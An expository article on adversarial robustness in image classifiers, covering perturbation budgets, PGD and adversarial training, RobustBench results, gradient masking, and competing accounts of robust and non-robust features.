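# Robust features in neural networks, and whether adversarial training works through the same ones

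## Adversarial perturbations, adversarial training and the question of shared features

A neural network that classifies images relies on pixel patterns that correlate with the correct class. Some of these patterns, called robust features, stay informative when an attacker alters the image slightly. Others are useful on unaltered images but become uninformative, or even indicate the wrong class, after a change too small for most people to notice. Standard networks, trained only on unaltered images, fail almost completely under attack. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, makes it far more resistant.

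Adversarial training may protect a network by making it rely on robust features. If so, robust networks of different origins should have much in common. But adversarial training might also clean up features the network already had, stop overlapping features from activating each other, or remove weaknesses unrelated to any pattern in the data. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers tested on small, bounded pixel changes, and it may not carry over to other inputs or attacks.

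### Perturbations and their budgets

An image classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a probability for each class. CIFAR-10, the usual small dataset for experiments, consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and horse. Each pixel has three colour values, so each image is 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to between 0 and 1. ImageNet has a thousand classes and larger images, typically 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

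An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, chosen to make a network err. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines this with two conditions. The network's most probable class for x + δ must differ from the correct class, and the size of δ must not exceed a limit ε, the perturbation budget.

The size of a perturbation δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to 8 in either direction, or about 3% of the full range. On ImageNet the usual limit is 4/255.

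The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it applies to all the changes combined. A limit of 0.5, common on CIFAR-10, allows an attacker to shift one colour value by half its range if the rest stay the same. Spread evenly over the image, it allows each value to change by only a little over two steps out of 255. Moving every value by the full 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74. Robustness figures under different norms or limits are therefore not comparable, and a claim that a model is robust needs to specify both.

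To find a perturbation, an attacker with access to the network usually runs projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack needs a loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and it goes like this:

1. Start from the image plus a small random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each colour value, its sign tells the attacker whether raising that value would raise the loss or lower it.
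3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has strayed too far back to the limit ε, then return to step 2.

For an L-infinity budget, one round of this is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y))\big),$$

where f is the network, θ its weights and y the correct label. (The procedure climbs the loss. The "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss.) Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten rounds with α = 2/255 when they train networks on CIFAR-10.

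A simplified case helps explain why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose the score for "cat" were a weighted sum of the colour values. The best attack would move each value by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, and the score would shift by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 weights, that sum can be large even if every weight is tiny.

### Adversarial training and its price

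Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

The inner problem is to find the worst perturbation δ of each training image within the budget, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low under those perturbations. Setting δ to zero gives standard training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice researchers approximate it with a few rounds of PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-round attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

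Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, the share of test images a network classifies correctly without an attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists each network's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under attack. The table gives some RobustBench entries. WideResNet is a family of convolutional networks, and the two numbers in each name give the depth and width. Swin-L is a large vision transformer.

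| Data set and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, standard | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| | WideResNet-28-10, adversarially trained with 20 million synthetic images | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| | WideResNet-94-16, adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic images (top entry) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16, adversarially trained (top entry) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
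| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | ResNet-50, standard | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| | Swin-L, adversarially trained (top entry) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The ResNet-50 rows give the clearest comparison because the architecture is the same. The robust network's clean accuracy is 12.5 points lower and its robust accuracy about 35 points higher. Comparing the top entries with a small standard network understates their loss of clean accuracy, because they are bigger networks and, on CIFAR-10, have far more training images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks on the leaderboard with the published accuracy of standard networks of the same architecture. Where an exact match existed, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

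Training on more data reduces the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, report 84.62% clean and 55.27% robust accuracy for a WideResNet-34-10 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The slightly smaller network in the table, trained with 20 million synthetic images, has higher clean and robust accuracy.

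Bunzel notes that as of July 2026 the newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so its top entries are not quite the state of the art. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet with a billion-parameter network and more than a billion web images. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, a vision transformer, gets 95.13% clean and 72.03% robust accuracy. It is more accurate on clean images than the leaderboard's top entry but slightly less robust.

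A perfect score on attacked CIFAR-10 images is probably out of reach because some of the images no longer fit their original label. The conventional budget of 8/255 is meant to allow only changes too small to matter, but sometimes a horse no longer looks like a horse after the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from this small study that human accuracy also levels off near 90%.

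### When measured robustness is false

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget succeeds. Nobody can try every such perturbation, so testers run the attacks they have and count the images on which those attacks fail. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the measured figure is therefore only an upper bound, and a better attack may lower it.

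This worry matters because some networks are harder to attack than others, and PGD works only when the gradient gives it a useful direction. Suppose a defender adds a first layer that rounds every colour value to one of a few coarse levels. A tiny change to the image then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. A larger change, still within the budget, may nevertheless push values across a rounding threshold and flip the answer. Randomness inside the network also hampers PGD, because the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Even an ordinary network can have a nearly flat loss if it gives the correct class a probability very close to one.

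Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein assembled AutoAttack in 2020 to catch such cases without any tuning. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists the four attacks in AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual cross-entropy loss and one with a loss less likely to go flat when the network is very confident. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a boundary between classes. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so hiding the gradient is little defence against it. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

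*RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack improved on almost all the robustness evaluations in the original publications. Four defences from 2019 and 2020, at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 table, keep between 0% and 1.35% robust accuracy, hardly better than no defence. Croce and colleagues now restrict the leaderboard to networks that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. They also accept results from adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence.

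*MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operator that blocks small variations in the activations of an already robust network. It raised the accuracy of the top CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, and that of an ImageNet network from 59.56% to 62.12%. An attack that used a smooth approximation when computing gradients then reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to 73.10%. The best known estimate for the ImageNet network is now 58.92%. Both figures are slightly below the networks' accuracy without the operator.

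A network whose gradient is useless to an attacker can withstand a weak attack while relying on the same fragile patterns as before, so the reliability of an experiment on why networks resist attack depends on the strength of the attack it uses.

### The hypothesis and what "the same mechanism" can mean

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known version of the feature-based account. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so the classifier uses any signal that predicts the label, including signals no person would notice. Some of those signals are fragile, and an attacker can reverse the prediction by reversing them. In adversarial training, relying on a fragile signal raises the loss because the signal no longer predicts the label under the worst allowed perturbation.

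The hypothesis contains two claims that are easy to run together:

- A network resists adversarial perturbations because it relies on robust features, meaning features that stay correlated with the correct label under the worst allowed perturbation.
- Adversarial training produces robustness through those same features.

The claim about networks could be true even if the claim about adversarial training is false. For example, a network with only robust features to learn from might be robust, while adversarial training gets most of its effect some other way and changes the features as a by-product. To test the claim about networks, a researcher has to control which features a network can learn without changing the training method. To test the claim about adversarial training, a researcher also has to compare its effects on a network with the effects of relying on robust features without it.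 Whether adversarial training works through the same features depends on what "the same" means.

"Mechanism" can refer to patterns in the input. Two networks share a mechanism in this sense if, for example, both respond to the shape of a dog's ears and both ignore the same faint texture. The natural test is to build images that keep the patterns one network uses and scramble the rest, then check whether the other network still recognises them. Inverting an image produces roughly this kind of test image. Gradient descent starts from an unrelated picture and alters its pixels until its representation in a given network matches that of a chosen target image.

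"Feature" can also refer to a network's internal representation, meaning the activations of a chosen layer, usually the last one before the classifier. The researcher feeds the same images to both networks and measures how closely their activations correspond, typically ignoring differences such as a rotation or an overall change of scale. This is convenient, but it cannot replace a test of input patterns. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, warn that similar representations can hide reliance on different input features. For example, dog ears and dog fur appear together in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on the ears could represent every dog in the test set the same way as one that relies on the fur. Only an image with one and not the other would reveal the difference.

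In the most demanding, causal sense, two networks share robust features if the same mechanism keeps small input changes from affecting their outputs. Both might detect ears, and even represent dogs alike, yet be stable for different reasons. One may have dropped the fragile patterns that used to compete with the ears, while the other's ear detector may have become less sensitive to faint disturbances elsewhere in the image. Similarity measures cannot settle this, but researchers can gather evidence by changing the suspected cause, holding the rest as fixed as possible, and measuring whether robust accuracy under a strong attack changes. For example, they might strip the fragile patterns from the training images and train normally, or copy a single layer from a robust network into a standard one. The size of the effect matters as much as its presence. If training on the edited images gives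 only part of the robustness that adversarial training gives, then either the editing removed some robust features or adversarial training does something more.

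## What makes a feature robust

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that takes an image and returns a number. It might measure how furry an animal looks, or it might be a weighted sum of pixel values that matches nothing a person could name. They use two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data. Without this scaling, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful.

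### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho.$$

The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label and negative when the signs differ. The formula requires the average of this product over the data distribution D to be at least ρ. After the scaling, the average can't exceed 1. If a feature consistently has the opposite sign from the label, its negative is useful.

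A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations and "inf" is the lowest value any of them can produce. The attacker picks a separate δ for each image, and the feature must still agree with the label on average.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Its worst-case average is therefore negative, so the attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong class.

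A feature is robust only relative to a data distribution and a set of perturbations. Usefulness and robustness are both defined as averages, so a useful feature can indicate the wrong class for particular images even without an attack. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and studies how non-robust features mislead the standard networks on those images.

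The terms also have looser uses. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) calls a feature non-robust if an attack changes its value a lot, regardless of the class label. By the definition above, such a feature could still be robust if it still indicated the right class.

Only the first condition matters in standard training. In the simplest version of the framework, the loss is just the negative of the correlation between the label and a weighted sum of features.

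### Features of the data and features of a network

The definitions cover every possible function of the image, including those that no network computes, but in experiments researchers usually study the units of one trained network. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguish the two by using "feature" only for a unit in the representation layer and "pattern" for what the unit responds to. They define a pattern as a set of inputs, such as all images that contain a stop sign. Others mix the two senses. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) defines features as the outputs of neurons and then describes them as attributes of an image, such as the number of wings.

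Confusing the features in the data with the features a network relies on makes some bad inferences look sound. For example, if the data contain a useful non-robust feature, it doesn't follow that a given network relies on it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to comments in the online journal *Distill*, where they suggest that perhaps only certain architectures can learn such features.

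A network can be sensitive to a pattern that isn't a useful feature of the data. For example, a network trained on too few images may put a large weight on a combination of pixels that matched the labels by luck. An attacker can exploit that weight, even though the combination doesn't help predict the labels of new images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that don't directly use features of the data. Because some sensitivities don't come from such features, training on clean data won't necessarily remove them all.

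A fragile unit may still respond to a meaningful pattern. Springer and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a cat's whiskers. The whiskers are a small part of the image, so a small perturbation can disturb them, but they belong to a pattern that people recognise. Training may also cause the fragility. *Feature Averaging* (2024) argues that gradient descent can merge many localised, meaningful features into a single one that separates the classes well but is not robust.

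How useful a feature is depends partly on the learner. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built versions of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, meant to contain only robust or only non-robust features. They trained networks on each version and divided the accuracy by what the same method achieves on ordinary images. Ordinary supervised training scored 0.88 with the robust features and 0.65 with the non-robust ones. A diffusion model, which learns without labels by restoring noisy images, scored 0.86 and 0.14. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. This doesn't conflict with the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, which only requires a useful feature to correlate with the label, but their sense of "useful" is weaker than the everyday one.

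### The linear case

For a linear feature, f(x) = w·x, the effect of the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Under a perturbation δ,

$$y\,f(x+\delta)=y\,w\cdot x+y\,w\cdot\delta,$$

and the attacker controls only the last term. Its lowest possible value is −ε times the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, which is the largest value of w·u over all vectors u of size at most 1. So

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)=y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_*.$$

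If the budget limits the L-infinity norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the earlier "cat" score example, and the worst perturbation is δ = −yε·sign(w). If the budget limits the L2 norm, the dual norm is the L2 norm of w, and the worst δ points along w, towards the wrong class. In both cases, the same δ is worst for every image of a class, as *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) notes for the L-infinity case.

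Averaging over the data shows that a linear feature is robust exactly when

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[y\,w\cdot x]}{\|w\|_*}>\varepsilon.$$

The numerator is the feature's average signal. Doubling all the weights doubles both the numerator and the dual norm in the denominator, so only the ratio matters. This ratio equals the budget at which the attacker can cancel the signal on average. For a feature that is a single input value, the dual norm is 1, so Balcan and colleagues call an input value non-robust if its class average is within ε of zero.

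High input dimension can make a linear feature w·x easier to attack because |w·x| and the change an attacker can cause in it can grow at different rates. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that, under a fixed L-infinity limit, this change can grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions. Under the L2 norm, the smallest change that takes an image to the decision boundary has size |w·x|/‖w‖, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that small attacks are therefore possible when |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖.

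### One strong feature and 900 weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification task in which the most accurate signal is also the most fragile. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input value, x₁, equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. The d remaining values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, the mean of each remaining value is a tenth of a standard deviation from zero, in the direction of the correct label.

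The sign of one weak value matches the label 54% of the time. The average of all 900 still has mean 0.1y, but its standard deviation is 1/√900, or 1/30. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can shift every value by up to 0.2. Averaging removes random noise because the errors cancel, but the attacker pushes all 900 values in the same direction, so the shifts don't cancel. The mean of the average moves from 0.1y to −0.1y, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The same attack only moves x₁ from 1 to 0.8, or from −1 to −0.8, so its sign doesn't change. The table also gives the averages from the definitions, after scaling to unit variance.

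| Feature | Average of y·f(x) | The same under attack | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong value x₁ | 0.90 | 0.70 | 95% | 95% |
| One weak value | 0.10 | −0.10 | 53.98% | 46.02% |
| Average of 900 weak values | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.87% | 0.13% |

Which feature is more robust depends on the norm. Suppose the attacker has an L2 budget of 1.5 instead. Reversing x₁ takes a change of just over 1, so the strong feature fails completely. If the attacker spreads the whole budget evenly over the 900 weak values, each moves by only 0.05, and their average is still right 93% of the time.

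Standard training favors the weak features because together they outweigh the strong one. The best possible classifier adds up the log odds that each value contributes. The strong value contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, to whichever class it indicates. A weak value contributes only 0.02 to the correct class on average, but 900 of them contribute 18. This is nearly always enough to outweigh the strong value when it is wrong, which raises clean accuracy to 99.95%. Under the L-infinity attack, the weak values outweigh the strong value even when it is right, and accuracy drops to about 0.6%.

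Tsipras and colleagues prove a similar result for a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss penalises examples that the classifier misclassifies or only narrowly gets right. Their proof requires the weak signal to be slightly stronger, with η at least 4/√d. It compares two ways of distributing a fixed amount of weight. A classifier that puts most of the weight on the strong feature incurs a loss in the 5% of cases where that feature is wrong, and its average loss is more than 0.0008. Ignoring the strong feature gives an average loss of less than 0.0004.

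Tsipras and colleagues show that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% robust accuracy, even with unlimited training data. Minimising the loss under the worst perturbation makes the classifier drop the weak features, because each unit of weight on a weak feature adds only 0.1 of signal while the attack subtracts 0.2. The resulting classifier is 95% accurate with and without the attack. However, training may not reach that minimum. Balcan and colleagues prove that if the attacker and classifier take turns responding perfectly to each other's last move, the weights on non-robust features can keep flipping sign indefinitely.

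This construction shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but it doesn't show that photographs have the same structure. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by training linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. Its test accuracy was 92%, but fell to 15% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2. The adversarially trained classifier ignored pixels below a certain correlation and had 75% accuracy under attack. Standard training on only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels gave even better robustness than adversarial training. Choosing robust features was therefore enough for this simple problem, but a deep network's features are harder to separate than pixels, which a researcher can delete individually.

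### Goh's objection

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, one of the *Distill* comments, Goh (2019) looked for such features in real data, the CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. He measured the usefulness and robustness of linear features, one for each singular vector of the data (the independent directions in which the images vary). The fine-grained, high-frequency features were less robust but also less useful, and no feature was clearly both useful and non-robust.

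Goh then built such features from these components in two ways. The first combined many fragile features that were each only slightly useful, as Tsipras and colleagues had done. The second combined a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, which exposed a flaw in the definition.

A mixture of a strong signal and noise can meet the definition of a useful, non-robust feature even when the data contain no fragile signal. For example, suppose the data consist of the strong value x₁ from above and 900 values of pure noise, unrelated to the label. Multiplying the average of the noise values by 30 gives it unit variance, and adding x₁ and dividing the sum by √2 restores the scale. The mixture has a usefulness of 0.64, all of it due to x₁. An attacker who can shift each value by 0.2 can move the scaled noise average by 6, and the mixture's worst-case average falls to −3.7.

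Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their framework allows such mixtures, but argued that one of their experiments rules them out as the explanation of their results. In that experiment, they perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to another class, always the same one for a given original class, and relabelled the image as that class. If the network's fragile features had been mixtures of the kind Goh described, the perturbations would have flipped only the useless part. The robust part would still have indicated the original class, so a new network trained on these images would have learned to pair it with the wrong label and failed on ordinary test images. Instead, the new networks generalised to them.

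This is a good argument that some fragile features carry real information about the label, but it doesn't show that all of them do. Some may be contaminated features, which combine a robust signal with fragile noise. Adversarial training only has to remove the noise from these, so the network can keep the signal. When a feature's whole signal is fragile, the network must give up the feature and lose accuracy. Goh called finding a definition that separates the two cases an open problem.

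Balcan and colleagues describe another weakness of definitions based on averages. Suppose an input value is always 0 for one class and −1 or +1 with equal probability for the other. Both classes have the same mean, so the value itself has no correlation with the label, yet a small perturbation can't make the classes look alike. Under their alternative definition, a feature is non-robust if an attacker can make its distributions in the two classes nearly coincide. A feature can also be robust under the average-based definition but non-robust under theirs, if the class means lie just over 2ε apart but a perturbation can make the distributions almost the same.

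### Features from the neural tangent kernel

Single units are not the only way to divide a network's computation into features. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, derive features from the network's output as a whole. The neural tangent kernel measures, for any two images, how strongly a small training step on one would affect the output for the other:

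$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x').$$

This kernel changes during training in an ordinary network, but stays fixed in an idealised, infinitely wide network trained in very small steps. After training, the idealised network's output for a new image depends only on the kernel and the labels of the training images.

Tsilivis and Kempe compute the kernel for every pair of training images and split the resulting matrix into eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ. The prediction splits in the same way:

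$$f(x)=\sum_i f^{(i)}(x),\qquad f^{(i)}(x)=\lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x,X)\,v_i v_i^{\top}Y,$$

where X stands for the training images and Y for their labels. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every training image. The factor vᵢᵀY measures how well these numbers match the labels, and Θ(x,X)vᵢ extends them to a new image. Each term is a feature in the sense of the definitions, a function from images to numbers, and together the terms reproduce the whole prediction.

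They applied this to MNIST and to the car and airplane images in CIFAR-10, attacking each feature separately with a single gradient step. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust and looked much the same across architectures. One seemed to represent the dominant colour of the image and another its horizontal edges. Many other features were useful but not robust, and looked random to a person. Networks of this kind learn the features with large eigenvalues first, so they learn robust features before non-robust ones. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) later proved that the features with the largest eigenvalues are more robust.

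For these results, Tsilivis and Kempe judge a feature by its accuracy as a classifier, and count it as robust if an attacker can't reduce that accuracy to about zero. A single weak value in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues keeps 46% accuracy under attack, so it would count as robust by this standard, even though it is useful and non-robust by the correlation definition.

Tsilivis and Kempe also tried to build a robust classifier by keeping only the most robust kernel features. This gave some robustness in classifying cars and airplanes, but on the ten MNIST digits, every selection accurate enough to be interesting lost robustness. If adversarial training only selected among the features a standard network already has, one would expect this method to have worked better. However, the test applies only to idealised networks with fixed features, and a real network can also change its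 features as it trains.

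## How adversarial training changes the features a network learns

Adversarial training penalizes a network for relying on fragile signals, and the network can reduce this penalty in several ways. It may drop its fragile features and rely on the others (selection), keep its features but lose a fragile part of each one (cleaning), or keep every feature and change how much each one counts (reweighting).

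These accounts lead to different predictions. Under selection, whole features disappear, and clean accuracy should fall if they carried information that the remaining features lack. Under cleaning, each neuron's weights should stay close to what they were, and clean accuracy need not fall much. Under reweighting, the balance between features shifts gradually as the budget ε grows. In the strictest version of reweighting, the features never change, so refitting the weights that combine them would be enough to make the network robust.

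Nobody can list the features of photographs, so the theory uses artificial data in which the features are known.

### Reweighting in a two-Gaussian model

Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with opposite means, μ∗ and −μ∗, and the same covariance matrix Σ∗, which describes how widely the data spread in each direction. The learner estimates the mean and covariance by maximum likelihood, choosing the values μ and Σ that make the training data most probable, and classifies an input x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The inverse gives a lot of weight to directions with little spread, where even a small difference between the class means is reliable evidence.

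An attacker with an L2 budget can move an input equally far in any direction. A step of 0.2 uses the same amount of the budget in every direction, but it is large in a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 0.1 and small in one where they have a standard deviation of 1. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the classifier's vulnerability to this mismatch between the geometry of the data and that of the budget.

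In the robust version of the problem, the attacker moves each training point so as to make it as improbable as possible under the current estimates. The best attack pushes the point away from its class mean, and does so most strongly, relative to the spread, where the estimated variance is small. The learner then fits the attacked points and so overestimates the variance in those directions. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the learned mean is still the true one, while the learned covariance becomes

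$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}.$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which has the same spread in every direction. Without an attack, 1/λ is zero and the formula reduces to Σ∗. As ε grows, 1/λ rises and the identity makes up more of the sum, so the learned geometry is a blend of the data's and the attacker's.

For example, suppose the data have a coarse direction with class means of ±1 and a variance of 1, and a fine direction with class means of ±0.2 and a variance of 0.01. The table shows the formula's results for this case. The last column gives the budget at which an attacker cancels the classifier's average signal. This budget is the ratio introduced above for linear features.

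| Training budget ε | Weight on the fine direction, relative to the coarse one | Clean accuracy | Budget that cancels the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 98.7% | 0.25 |
| 0.06 | 7.8 | 97.8% | 0.33 |
| 0.29 | 1.7 | 90.8% | 0.67 |

The fine direction loses most of its influence, but however large 1/λ becomes in the formula, it keeps at least one fifth of the coarse direction's weight. That fraction is the ratio of their means. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, by contrast, adversarial training removes the weak features completely. Part of the difference comes from the norm. Under an L-infinity budget, even a tiny weight on a weak feature can hurt the classifier more than it helps. Under the L2 norm, the damage depends on the squared weights, so a small weight adds almost nothing to it.

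The theorem holds for perturbation budgets below an unspecified ε₀, and for a slightly relaxed problem that limits the perturbations' average squared size. The more important restriction is that the classifier is linear, so it has no hidden neurons to clean and can't build new features. The model therefore shows how reweighting would work but doesn't test it against the other accounts.

### Cleaning: small mixtures in every neuron

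Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that standard training already finds most of each robust feature. They use "feature" to mean the weights of a hidden neuron. In their account, adversarial training mostly removes a small fragile part of these weights from each neuron, without adding new robust features or deleting fragile ones.

Their data follow a sparse-coding model in which each input is x = Mz + ξ. The columns M₁ to M_d of the matrix M are patterns at right angles to one another, the vector z records how strongly each pattern is present, and ξ is noise. Each image contains only a few of the patterns, because only about k of the d entries of z are non-zero, with k below √d. Most of the non-zero entries have a size of about 1/√k. The label is the sign of the sum of w∗ⱼzⱼ over all patterns, where the coefficients w∗ⱼ are similar in size.

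The network has one hidden layer, whose neurons output zero until their input passes a threshold. Training from random weights goes through two stages:

1. Some neurons happen to start out slightly better aligned with one pattern than with any other. Gradient descent widens this lead until the pattern dominates the neuron's weights.
2. As the loss falls, each step also adds a little of every other pattern. Gradient descent moves a neuron's weights towards whatever correlates with the label, and the sum of all the patterns, each multiplied by its w∗ⱼ, always does.

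A typical neuron ends up with weights

$$w_i\approx\Theta(1)\,M_j+\sum_{j'\ne j}\Theta\!\left(\tfrac{k}{d}\right)w^*_{j'}M_{j'},$$

where Θ means "of the order of". The first term is the neuron's own pattern. The sum is what Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, since it contains a trace of everything else. Random initialisation isn't to blame for the mixtures: even a network that starts with pure patterns acquires them if standard training continues.

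A numerical example shows why an attacker can exploit the mixtures. Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, each image contains 50 of them, the network has one neuron per pattern, and all the unspecified constants are 1. On an ordinary image, about 50 neurons are active. Each contributes about 0.07 towards one class or the other, and these contributions largely cancel, so the total is typically around 0.5. The mixture changes each active neuron's input by only about 0.005 towards the correct class.

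The attacker adds a perturbation of L2 size 0.1, a tenth of the length of the image's signal, spread evenly over all 10,000 patterns. Each pattern changes by 0.001, which hardly affects a pure neuron. But a mixture adds up all 10,000 changes, each multiplied by 0.005, which shifts every active neuron by 0.05 towards the wrong class. The shifts add up to 2.5 over 50 neurons, easily enough to reverse the answer.

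Standard training doesn't remove the mixtures because they barely affect the loss on ordinary images, which never contain a little of every pattern at once. Adversarial training uses attacked images, which do, so the mixtures raise the loss and gradient descent shrinks them.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training on these data gives nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training that starts from the resulting weights gives nearly perfect robust accuracy, and using a one-step attack during training is enough to protect against every perturbation within the budget. As d grows, the squared length of the change that adversarial training makes to the weights becomes a vanishing fraction of their total squared length.

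They also prove that if a classifier can only reweight the fixed features of the network's neural tangent kernel, small L-infinity attacks make it wrong at least about half the time, whatever the weights. Adversarial training of the network itself succeeds on the same task, which counts against the idea that adversarial training only reweights fixed features. Tsilivis and Kempe's failure to get robust digit classifiers by selecting kernel features also counts against this idea.

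To test the account on real networks, Allen-Zhu and Li compared the weights of neurons in AlexNet and ResNet-34, two convolutional networks, before and after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They used absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point the same or opposite ways and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity between a neuron's weights before and after adversarial training was at least about 0.8 for most neurons. The similarity between a trained neuron and its own random starting point, or between two different neurons, was mostly below about 0.2. In the ResNet-34 comparison, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to more than 42%.

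This is decent evidence that robustness doesn't require a new set of neurons, but "a small part" understates the change. With a cosine of 0.8, 36% of the squared length of the new weights is perpendicular to the old ones. (Removing the mixture in the numerical example would give a cosine of 0.89.) Allen-Zhu and Li also compared one layer at a time, with the earlier layers frozen at robust weights, and stopped adversarial training once accuracy matched that of a fully robust network. They stopped there because longer training can change individual neurons a great deal, and two neurons can even swap places. The measurement therefore shows that a modest change can be enough, but not how far neurons move in ordinary adversarial training.

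Rebuilding perturbations from the features of robust networks gave more direct signs of mixtures of features. It takes many of these features at once to rebuild a perturbation that fools a standard network, and fewer to rebuild one that fools a robust network. Ordinary images can also be rebuilt with fewer features from robust networks than from standard ones.

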